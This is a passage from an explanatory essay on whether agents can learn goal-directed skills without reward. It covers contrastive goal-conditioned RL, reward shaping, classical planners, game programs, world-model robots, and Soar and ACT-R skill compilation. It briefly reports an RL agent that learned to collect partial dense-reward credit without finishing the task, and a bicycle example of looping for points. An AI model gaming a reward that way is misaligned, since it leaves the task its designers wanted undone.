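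The agent still succeeded at all four tasks, first doing so after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. All five runs, each from a different random starting point, went on to solve the arm tasks. On every task, the agent succeeded more often than a version that practised on a human-made set of easy, medium and hard goals.

The arm learned skills in a sensible order, well before it first reached the goal. It learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, then to pick it up and carry it. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over or knocking the peg against the box. Without reward, agents more often switch between actions without committing to a course. Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence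 of Rewards*, got their agent to commit to one by having it find subgoals and giving it an intrinsic reward for each.

As successes became common, the arm moved the object to fewer new places. The agent learned different methods in different runs. In one, it pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, and in another it lifted the block and gently put it down. When Liu and colleagues shifted the object by up to 5 cm along each axis, the agent coped well if the shift came at the start of an attempt and somewhat less well if it came in the middle.

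They also ran four comparison methods with the same single goal. Three used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from reward. The first of these used a reward of 1 near the goal, the second added hindsight relabelling to that reward, and the third used a dense reward, which gives partial credit for progress. The fourth method generated its own intermediate goals. Only the fourth method reached the goal more than rarely, and only in the maze.

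The most surprising of these results is that the dense reward failed. Liu and colleagues checked that the agent's reward rose during training, so it was learning to collect partial credit without completing the task. This shows that partial credit can be dangerous, but dense rewards can still teach these skills, since, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work had used them to solve the tasks.

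### The reward inside the agent

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well, but they found some clues. The agent did worse when its policy practised only on the hard goal. It also explored poorly when a single network took in the state, action and goal together and replaced the inner product of two lists. (For memory reasons this comparison used smaller batches of data.)

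Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow the action, with nearer states counting for more. The score for the goal $g$ is then

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_f)^\top\psi(g)\right]$$

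where $s_f$ is a future state. The right-hand side is the average similarity between the agent's future states and the goal, as the agent represents them. If half the future after an action lies in states with a similarity of 0.8 and half in states with 0.2, the action scores 0.5. An agent that picks high-scoring actions is therefore maximising a discounted sum of rewards, where the reward for each state is how much it resembles the goal.

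Before training, the agent represents all states almost identically, so they all seem similar to the goal. Training the networks to distinguish states that actually follow from those that don't spreads out the representations of visited states. Features these states share with the goal don't help with that distinction, so the visited states become less similar to the goal, and the agent heads for places that still resemble it. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the states that actually follow, and the states leading to it become more similar to it.

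This resembles the effect of the penalty for each step on the chain. In both cases the agent starts with overly optimistic estimates everywhere and lowers them only for the states it has visited. Bastankhah and colleagues draw the same comparison with R-MAX, a classic algorithm that assumes every state gives the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise.

The researchers tested the explanation on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They replaced the neural networks with a table that stored a list of numbers for each state. The agent most often visited the states least similar to the goal until it solved the puzzle, and then most often visited the most similar ones. When the researchers stored a single similarity number for each pair of states instead of the lists, the agent needed about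 100 times as much experience.

They also changed the similarities directly. In a maze of four rooms, they made a patch of one room look exactly like the goal and kept it that way. The agent visited that room far more often, and even on attempts that reached the real goal, it often went to the patch first. When they made a room look like the opposite of the goal, the agent avoided it and found another route.

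The explanation seems incomplete. When Liu and colleagues set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored, although the theory suggests it should have moved on. In the four-room maze, the table version did move on when pursuing an imaginary goal. This difference may arise because the theory assumes that learning about visited states leaves the representation of the goal unchanged, which holds less well for a neural network.

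*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) extends the idea by removing the goal. It turns the contrastive score into an intrinsic reward for visiting states from which the agent's later states are hard to predict.

### Deeper networks

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, applied the same kind of contrastive learning to ten simulated tasks, with an arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid body. Their agents practised on a range of goals, unlike the agent with a single hard goal. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers, and Wang and colleagues tried many more. They counted how many of the 1,000 steps in an attempt the agent spent near its goal:

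| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, bin picking (hard) | 38 | 219 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest relative gain, about a thousandfold in the humanoid's big maze, is the least impressive result, since the agent still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. The change in the basic humanoid task matters more. With a four-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, while with 16 layers it walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault the wall in the U-shaped maze.

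The extra layers seem to help partly by improving the critic's estimate of distance. In one ant maze, the agent has to start by walking away from the goal to get around a wall. The four-layer critic gave high scores to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when the wall was in the way, while the 64-layer critic's scores reflected distance along the corridor.

The deep contrastive agents outperformed all the other methods, including two that combined reward with hindsight relabelling, on eight of the ten tasks. On the two humanoid mazes, they only matched soft actor-critic. They were also slow to train. With 64 layers, they took 11 hours on the basic humanoid task, compared with half an hour for soft actor-critic. Extra depth helped the reward-based methods little or not at all, and it mostly failed to help contrastive learning from a fixed set of old data.

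In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a deep network only on experience that a shallow agent had collected. It did about as badly as a shallow network trained on the same experience. When a deep agent collected the experience, the deep network did much better than the shallow one. So the agent has to collect informative experience, because a deeper network can't make up for the lack of it.

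These experiments are good evidence for the weak claim. However, they all come from overlapping groups of researchers, and every task has a goal that one can specify as a state to reach. It would be awkward to specify "ride smoothly" or "at most one fall in ten" that way.

The experiments don't support the strong claim, which rules out any scoring beyond a check on whether the agent met the goal. The contrastive agent learns without even that check, but its critic scores every action, and training pushes the policy towards actions with higher scores. A value function does the same job for an agent with reward. Liu and colleagues themselves point out that, when the set of states is finite, their objective is equivalent to maximising a reward of 1 for being at the goal. The experiments also don't test the middle claim, because the agent has no written heuristics to choose among.

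### Adding a heuristic to the reward

A designer often knows something useful about the task, such as that the flag is to the north. The designer can use this knowledge to give the agent a bonus for progress, but a careless bonus can change what the agent ought to do. Suppose an agent riding a bicycle gets 1 point for every metre it rides towards a target and loses nothing for riding away. It can then ride in circles forever and collect points on half of each lap.

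In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer writes a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives a rough estimate of how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. The bonus pays the agent for entering a promising state and takes the payment back when it leaves. Over an attempt that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the intermediate terms cancel:

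$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to 0 wherever an attempt ends, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

For example, take an agent that receives a reward of −1 for every step, with a discount factor of 1, and starts ten steps from the flag. Let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps remaining. The total reward for the direct route rises from −10 to 0. For a route with one step in the wrong direction and another to undo it, the total rises from −12 to −2. The direct route is still better by 2, but the agent can now tell which way to go from a single step, because each step towards the flag gives a reward of 0 and each step away gives −2.

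A misleading potential also leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent takes longer to find it. Suppose the designer uses straight-line distance, and the agent is standing against a wall with the flag two steps away on the other side but 20 steps away on foot. With an accurate potential, the best total reward from there would be 0, which is where the agent's estimates start. With the straight-line potential it is −18, so the agent has to gradually lower its estimates to about that value. Until then, it tends to stay near the wall, because each step away from it gives a reward of −2.

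Overestimating the distance to the flag can be worse than underestimating it. Suppose a doorway is ten steps from the flag, but the designer's potential puts it at 100. An agent on the square before it, correctly marked as 11 steps away, gets $-1 - 100 + 11 = -90$ for stepping into the doorway. If it goes on through, the next reward is 90, which offsets this. But if it turns back, it credits the offsetting reward to turning back and is left with an estimate of −90 for going in. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then avoid the doorway until its estimates for the other actions on that square have fallen below −90.

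With enough exploration, the agent can recover from either mistake. But more practice would not have stopped the agent in the four-room maze from taking detours to the false patch, as long as Bastankhah and colleagues held the patch fixed. The agent received internal reward for every moment it spent in a state that resembled the goal and lost none when it left, so going to the patch really was worthwhile by that measure.

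Shaping supports none of the three claims. The designer writes both the reward and the potential, and the agent receives only their sum, so it cannot consult the heuristic, compare it with another or discard it. A very good heuristic makes each outcome more informative, but the agent still has to act and learn from the resulting number.

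## Planning towards a goal with hand-written heuristics

An agent that plans can use a heuristic directly, without receiving it as part of a reward. Researchers have built planning programs since the 1950s.

### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that works by means-ends analysis. It repeats three steps:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find a difference.
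2. Choose an operator, an action whose effects the program knows, that reduces this kind of difference.
3. Apply the operator. If something prevents this, make removing the obstacle a subgoal and begin again at step 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, three discs start on the left peg and the goal is to move them all to the right peg. The most important difference between the current state and the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. The program selects the operator that moves it to the right peg, but two discs lie on top of it, so the program sets the subgoal of getting those two onto the middle peg. The medium disc can't move there yet because the small one is on top of it, so the program sets another subgoal, to put the small disc on the right peg. Nothing blocks that move, so the program makes it, then moves the medium disc to the middle peg, puts the small disc on top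 of it, and moves the large disc to the right peg. It then does the same for the medium disc and finishes in seven moves, the fewest possible.

This works because the program deals with the largest misplaced disc first. If it began with the smallest, it would get the small and medium discs onto the target peg and then have to take both off again to make room for the large one. The designer supplies this ordering of differences, along with a table of which operators reduce which differences.

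A trace in *General Problem Solver*, an online summary of the theory, shows another heuristic, which is to reject a subgoal that is no easier than the current one. The program has to turn the logical formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It swaps the two halves, which leaves "not-P implies Q" where it needs "Q or P". It considers a rule for exchanging "and" and "or", but would first have to remove "implies", and it rejects that subgoal as no easier. A different rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", and one more swap completes the proof. Without the rejection test, the program could keep setting subgoals that bring it no closer to a solution.

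### The cost of search

If an agent can choose among $b$ actions at every step and the goal is $d$ steps away, there are $b^d$ sequences to consider. With ten actions and twelve steps, that is a trillion. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need eleven and a half days, and a thirteenth step would raise this to almost four months.

Heuristics shorten the search. A rule that excludes half the actions at each step leaves $5^{12}$ sequences, or about 244 million, which take four minutes to check. Subgoals shorten it further. If the agent knows two states that it should pass through, after four steps and after eight, it can replace one long search with three short ones of $10^4$ sequences each. Checking all 30,000 takes 0.03 seconds. But if the subgoals are not on a workable route, the short searches will not find a way to the goal.

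A heuristic can also estimate the remaining distance. The A* algorithm, which navigation programs often use, always extends the route with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach square $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the number still to go. Suppose the goal is ten squares east on an open grid. A search without an estimate examines all 181 squares that are closer to the start than the goal is. With the grid distance as its estimate, A* examines only the ten squares on the direct line. If there is a wall in the way, it examines more, but it still finds a shortest route as long as $h$ never overestimates.

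The General Problem Solver also saves effort by reasoning backwards from the goal, since it considers only operators relevant to the current difference. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, argue that this is more tractable than projecting every possible action forward, and that human thinking mostly works this way. Reasoning backwards helps less when many states would satisfy the goal, as in chess, where a program can't list every possible checkmate and work back from there.

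An agent can also learn its subgoals. Cheng and Brown, in *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, point out that A* needs a representation of every state in advance, which is rarely available in large, realistic tasks. Their agent moves at random and then deletes the loops from its record, so the path A, B, C, B, D becomes A, B, D. A network trained on these shortened paths predicts a state between the agent and its goal. The agent applies the network repeatedly to bring the subgoal closer, until a simple local policy can reach it. In one navigation task, this agent did better than agents that used the same subgoals to speed up learning from reward. The result supports the weak claim, though only in a small test environment.

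### Hand-written and learned evaluation in games

Chess programs can rarely search to the end of the game, so they stop after a number of moves and evaluate the positions they reached. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated each position by combining about 8,000 features, which its designers had chosen and largely weighted by hand. It examined around 200 million positions a second.

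AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from the results of games against itself. In a 1,000-game match its developers reported in 2018, it won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, a leading program that then used a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's better evaluation more than compensated for searching a thousandth as many positions. Stockfish's developers have since replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network.

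Both programs planned, so the match showed only that a learned heuristic can guide planning better than a hand-written one. But AlphaZero learned its heuristic from reward, so it is evidence against the middle and strong claims in chess.

Hand-written rules performed best in NetHack, a text-based game in which the player has to descend through a dungeon of about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. The dungeon is new in every game, and death is permanent. With 113 possible actions at each step, there are about $3\times10^{20}$ possible ten-step sequences, and a winning game lasts hundreds of thousands of steps.

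*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition between rule-based and learning programs. The entirely rule-based AutoAscend won with a median score of 5,300, and rule-based programs took the top three places. AutoAscend scored nearly three times as much as the best entry in the neural category, which used a neural network only for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap at more than four times, probably because it leaves out such hybrids.

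AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt one another. It explores until it sees a monster, then fights, and stops fighting if it urgently needs to heal. To avoid starving, it eats fresh, safe corpses, falls back on stored rations when hungry, and prays when it is fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. A programmer can write the prayer rule in one line after reading a guide to the game. An agent that learns from reward would have to discover from its scores that a prayer can save it and that praying again too soon is dangerous. Hambro and colleagues list this kind of long-range credit assignment among the main weaknesses of the learning programs.

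A median score of 5,300 is only just above what players consider a beginner's score. No program came close to winning, and human players who win score about 7 million on average. Some entries stayed on the top level of the dungeon or quit early to protect their median, which was a form of reward hacking by the programmers. The programmers also kept resubmitting their programs and seeing new scores, so they were using scores to select among written heuristics, as the middle claim describes, except that people wrote the heuristics.

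Piterbarg and colleagues later trained neural networks to imitate AutoAscend. This produced the best neural player up to then, but larger networks and more data alone did not close the gap. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 raised its mean score from about 2,000 to about 6,000 by revising its own notes and tools between games. The other five models tested finished below 2,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with AutoAscend's, because the competition took the median over thousands of games. Each mean here comes from sets of ten games, so a single good game can raise it a lot (one scored 25,822). Some researchers now also report a measure, described in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), that uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player who got as far as the agent did is to win.

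### The bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, whose reward hypothesis appeared earlier, drew a general conclusion from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress stalled, and more general methods overtook these programs by using far more computing power. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over programs that relied more on human understanding of chess. The essay therefore argues against writing a planner's knowledge by hand, but not against planning.

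The best reply is probably *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019) by the machine learning researcher Max Welling. Welling accepts that a learner with enough data needs little built-in knowledge, but says human knowledge has to fill the gaps where data are scarce. AlphaZero could easily play itself millions of times, but a robot learning to carry cups can't practise on that scale.

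NetHack complicates both positions. Data were not scarce in the ordinary sense, since one team in the 2021 competition trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps and still lost to hand-written rules. But an agent that keeps dying near the entrance gets very little experience of the deeper dungeon, however long it trains. Sutton could reply that his lesson concerns the long run, and that a general language model is now making progress on the game. But that model improved by writing rules, so his lesson may be an argument against having people write heuristics rather than against using them.

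### Fixed objectives and a learned world model

The General Problem Solver needed a designer to write down what every operator does. This is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but impractical for a robot hand closing around a cup. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed that an agent should learn what its actions do by predicting their results, while its basic objectives stay fixed.

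In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state, a cost module scores the states that the world model predicts, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost is hard-wired, such as a penalty for damage. The other part is a critic that learns to predict costs beyond the end of the plan. LeCun also wants world models at several levels, so that an agent can plan a journey in large steps and work out the details later. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises the aim as planning without explicit reward modelling. In talks, LeCun has recommended using reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic.

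The proposal is closer to using reward than this suggests. The critic is a value function with the sign reversed, and a designer who writes the hard-wired costs is more or less writing a reward function. So the proposal would not support even the weak claim unless the fixed objective were as general as "make the scene look like this picture".

Meta's researchers gave a robot arm that objective in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that predicts a summary of the next image, as a grid of numbers, rather than every pixel. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control, to predict how the summary changes after each movement. They gave the second network no rewards and no labels showing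 which task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt had succeeded.

To act, the robot needs a photograph of the finished task. It looks for the actions $a$ that minimise

$$E(a) = \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $z$ is the summary of the current image, $s$ is the position of the hand and gripper, $P$ is the world model's prediction, and $z_g$ is the summary of the goal photograph. The double bars add up the differences between the two grids, entry by entry. The robot draws 800 actions at random, predicts the result of each, and keeps the best. It draws the next 800 from around those, and after ten rounds carries out the action it has settled on. Then it looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

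The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned by imitating human operators on far more data. Each figure is the average of ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
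| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the robot received two additional photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. It pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. So people had already divided the problem into subgoals, which the General Problem Solver does for itself. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

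A successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), trained world models on 6,692 hours of activity from 12 types of robot and gave them only one photograph of the final state. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked up and placed one in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the robot had no intermediate photographs.

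Their simulations show why this is hard. In one task, a kitchen appliance stood between the arm and its goal. Among models trained to predict only two steps ahead, larger ones did not reliably do better. With training on ten-step predictions, the larger models got the arm around the appliance, while the smallest ones left it stuck on the wrong side. The heuristic, similarity to the goal, misleads the agent here just as straight-line distance does when a wall is in the way.

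A better representation of the scene can improve the heuristic. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that a planner that represents the scene as separate objects had a success rate of 86.1% on simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for one that uses an updated version of V-JEPA 2. A better predictor alone raised the second planner's success rate to 58.3%.

### What prediction changes

Deep Blue used knowledge that people wrote, while AlphaZero learned its knowledge from reward. A world model is a third source of knowledge. It makes credit assignment easier because the agent can check each prediction immediately. It also lets people give the robot a new task with just a new photograph. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction errors fell in a regular way as they increased computing power, and that planning usually improved too, so world models also fit Sutton's lesson.

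*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes V-JEPA 2 as planning without any task-specific training or reward. This is good evidence for the weak claim. It also partly supports the strong claim, because the robot never learns from a score for its actions. It scores only imagined futures, and uses those scores to choose an action, not to train a policy. But the strong claim is about learning from attempts, which this robot doesn't do. If it drops a cup, it plans again with the same world model and may well drop the next one. It also never had to discover how to grasp, since its training videos came from people who already knew how. The experiments don't test the middle claim, because the robot has only one heuristic and so can't select among several.

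The robot also has to plan every movement from scratch. V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds to choose an action, so the 18 steps of picking up and placing a cup require almost five minutes of planning. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) also notes this repeated optimisation as a drawback of the method. Zholus and colleagues used many processors at once to cut the planning time to several seconds for a plan of several steps, but that is still too slow for real-time control. Longer plans are harder to make because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate.

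Faster computers will shorten the wait, but a trained policy avoids the search altogether. Of the five jobs of reward, the photograph defines success and the world model is used to find which actions help, but nothing makes the skill automatic, so the hundredth cup takes as much computation as the first unless the agent stores what its planning finds.

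## Turning deliberate problem solving into automatic skill

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the early 1980s, stores the results of its planning. Newell had earlier helped write the General Problem Solver. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a program that provides general mechanisms for memory, decisions and learning, to which a designer adds knowledge about particular tasks.

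Soar's way of learning, called chunking, came from a theory of human practice. Newell and Rosenbloom started from the observation that the time a person needs for a task falls as a power of the number of times they have done it. If doubling the practice cuts the time by a quarter, a task that takes 100 seconds on the first attempt takes 75 on the second, 56 on the fourth and 42 on the eighth. They proposed that people store patterns they have already worked out, called chunks, and reuse them.

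### From an impasse to a stored rule

A Soar agent acts by choosing operators, such as moving to the next room. Some of its rules propose operators, others express preferences ("A is better than B", "reject C"), and others carry out the chosen operator. All rules that match the situation fire at the same time, and a fixed procedure then uses the preferences to pick an operator.

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach another room and has no rules for choosing between the adjacent ones. With some invented details, it might learn like this:

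1. Impasse. The robot is in the hall and its goal is the kitchen. Its rules propose moving to the study or to the corridor, but no rule prefers either, so Soar registers a tie.
2. Subgoal. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace for breaking the tie, where the agent can try moves in imagination.
3. Search. The agent imagines entering the study, which has no other exit. It then imagines entering the corridor, which opens on to the kitchen.
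4. Solution. The agent marks the corridor as the best choice. That breaks the tie, so Soar discards the substate and the robot sets off.
5. Stored rule. Soar traces back through the rules that produced this preference and collects the facts about the original situation that they used. These become the conditions of a new rule: if a proposed move leads to a room that opens on to the goal room, mark that move as best.

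The new rule has no condition about the study, because the preference for the corridor didn't depend on it. Soar also replaces particular objects, such as the hall and the kitchen, with variables. The next time the robot is two doors from any goal, the rule fires and no impasse occurs. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) lists this kind of transfer to new situations as one of the requirements for a general learning mechanism.

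The agent receives no reward at any step. Its search ends when an imagined situation meets the goal, and the rule comes from a record of its reasoning. The agent assigns credit by explanation, so one example is enough to learn the rule. The bicycle learner, by contrast, needed several rides to discover which way to steer, because a score of −1 didn't show why the bicycle fell.

But the explanation is only as good as the agent's model of its own actions. Laird writes that the current version of chunking produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. If the corridor door is locked and the agent's model omits this, the new rule will send the robot to the locked door faster than deliberation would.

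Chunking teaches the robot nothing new, since it could already have worked out everything it stores. However, *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, which describes a Soar agent that learns from a person's instructions, points out that reasoning in a subgoal can include inductive steps, which go beyond what the agent already knows. A chunk built on such a step contains new information, which may be wrong.

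Chunking also limits what the agent can report about its skill. While the robot compares the two doors, the comparison is in its working memory, where other rules can examine it. Chunking turns a deliberate heuristic like this into a stored rule that fires automatically when its conditions match. A Soar agent can't inspect its stored rules, so it can no longer examine the heuristic.

Chunking supports the strong claim for the third job of reward, making skill automatic. The agent needs only a check on whether it has met the goal, and it learns by reasoning about the attempt. This support is limited to tasks where the agent already has an accurate model of what its operators do. In Soar, a programmer has usually written that model.

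### From instructions to compiled rules

ACT-R, the other long-established cognitive architecture, grew out of work by the psychologist John Anderson and puts more emphasis on modelling people. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) proposes that a learner first interprets facts about a task and later acquires procedures with those facts built in.

Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation* (2003), describe how ACT-R makes this change, using a simplified air traffic control game. The agent begins with written instructions in memory. One instruction is that to land a plane, it should look at Hold Level 1, an area of the screen. A separate fact gives the location of Hold Level 1 as the bottom left. Three general rules, usable in any task, put this knowledge into practice:

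1. If there is a task to do, fetch the next instruction for it.
2. If the instruction is to look at something, fetch its location.
3. If a location has arrived from memory, move the eyes there.

Fetching facts is slow because the agent can fetch only one at a time. When two rules fire in succession, ACT-R can merge them and write the fetched fact into the new rule. Merging the first two rules gives "to land a plane, fetch the location of Hold Level 1". Merging the result with the third gives "to land a plane, look at the bottom left of the screen", which doesn't require fetching any facts.

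ACT-R allows each rule at most one retrieval from memory. Without this limit, an agent could merge the steps for adding three numbers into one rule that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people generally can't do even after long practice. With the limit, the agent can learn a rule that 1, 2 and 3 make 6, but has to learn a separate rule for 9, 3 and 4.

Compilation can also preserve an overly general lesson. If the agent remembers successfully landing a DC-10 on the short runway and follows that example, it may compile the rule "land DC-10s on the short runway", even though the game allows this only in some weather and runway conditions.

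Taatgen and Lee compared their model with data from 65 college students playing the game. Planes joined a queue about every seven seconds, and the players had to move them through holding positions and land them before they ran out of fuel. The comparison covered the first ten trials, each lasting ten minutes. The researchers ran the model five times with ACT-R's default settings, without tuning them to fit the students' data.

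The number of planes the model landed rose over the trials much as the students' did, with an r² of 0.97. An r² of 1 would mean that one curve could be stretched and shifted to match the other exactly. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate well, so the high r² is weaker evidence than it seems. The times for individual keystrokes are a harder test, and their r² was 0.87. The model was also much slower than the students at moving planes between holding levels, because it checked for a possible landing before every move.

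The model also changed its strategy without being told to. At first it took one plane from the queue, landed it, and went back for another. As it got faster, planes arrived in the holding area more quickly than the runways could take them, so it began to keep the area full and give priority to landings, a change that students also make.

In the first few trials the model did better than the students. It began with complete instructions, a reasonable strategy and the location of everything on the screen, while the students had to discover some of this as they played. Taatgen and Lee accept that the model starts with too much knowledge.

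The experiment is good evidence that written instructions can become fast skill through compilation. It doesn't show that people learn without scores, because the students earned 50 points for a landing and lost 100 when a plane ran out of fuel. ACT-R also estimates how well each rule works, so compilation alone may not explain the close fit.

### When stored rules slow the agent down

An agent saves time with a stored rule only if checking whether the rule applies takes less time than the work it replaces. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *A Transformational Analysis of Expensive Chunks*, define the utility problem as the case where a program takes longer to run after learning than before. Steven Minton, who studied the problem in the 1980s, estimated the worth of a rule as

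$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of checking}$$

Suppose a rule applies in one situation out of 20 and saves 50 milliseconds when it does, an average of 2.5 milliseconds per situation. If checking whether it applies takes 4 milliseconds, the agent loses an average of 1.5 milliseconds per situation and would be faster without the rule. Minton's program made such estimates and discarded rules that took more time to check than they saved.

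Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the problem in Soar. They ran eight tasks before and after chunking, counting the actions that the rules performed and timing the matching of rules to situations:

| Task | Chunks learned | Actions before ÷ actions after | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
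| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 | 0.25 |

Chunking reduced the number of actions in every task by a factor of at least five. But in the last four tasks, each action took so much longer that the agent was slower overall. On the magic square, five new rules made each action take about 25 times as long, and the whole task took four times as long.

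The delay comes from rules with several linked variables. For example, a rule might apply when the agent is at a point $x$, $x$ connects to $z$, and $z$ connects to $y$. To check it, Soar must try every $z$ that connects to $x$, then every $y$ that connects to each $z$. If every point has four neighbours, that makes 16 combinations, and a rule with six links has 4,096. When the agent first found the route, a heuristic may have guided it there almost directly. The stored rule doesn't include that heuristic, and the agent can't control the matching process, so Soar tries every combination.

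Tambe and colleagues solved the problem by restricting the language for writing rules, so that the time needed to check a chunk grows only in proportion to its length. The restriction forces designers to describe some tasks more clumsily. The problem was also rare, since these four were the only cases they found among several dozen Soar tasks. Laird reports that in the current version, chunks save far more time than they take to create.

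So the utility problem is a reason for an agent to score its rules, but not to learn from reward. A program like Minton's, which writes rules from its own experience and keeps those that score well, has the form the middle claim describes. But the score measures how much time a rule saves, not whether it leads to success.

### Choosing between rules that conflict

Another difficulty is that two rules can recommend different actions when nothing the agent knows favours either. Suppose a robot can take two equally short routes to the kitchen, and the door on one sticks one time in three. If the robot's model of doors doesn't include sticking, look-ahead rates the routes as equal. The 1985 version of Soar chose at random between equal options, so a robot running it would keep trying the sticking door half the time.

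ACT-R deals with such conflicts by giving each rule a number. The version that Taatgen and Lee used estimated the rule's chance of reaching the goal and the time this would take. If reaching the goal is worth 20 seconds of effort, a rule that works 80% of the time and takes 5 seconds is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11. A rule that works half the time and takes 2 seconds is worth 8. Later versions learn the number, called utility, directly from reward, with the same update that the bicycle learner used:

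$$U(n) = U(n-1) + \alpha\,[R(n) - U(n-1)]$$

$U(n)$ is the rule's utility after its $n$th use, and $R(n)$ is the reward it receives for that use. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a reward of 10 each time, utility rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 10 with each use. ACT-R also subtracts the number of seconds between a rule's use and the reward, so a rule that fired three seconds before a reward of 10 receives 7.

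The agent usually picks the matching rule with the highest utility, but random noise makes it occasionally try the others. A newly compiled rule normally starts with a utility of 0, and each time the agent compiles it again, its utility moves towards that of the rule it would replace. If the older rule has a utility of 10, the new rule's utility rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88. The agent therefore keeps following its instructions for a while before the new rule takes over. Compilation creates the automatic rule without reward, but in ACT-R, when the agent starts using that rule depends partly on utilities learned from reward.

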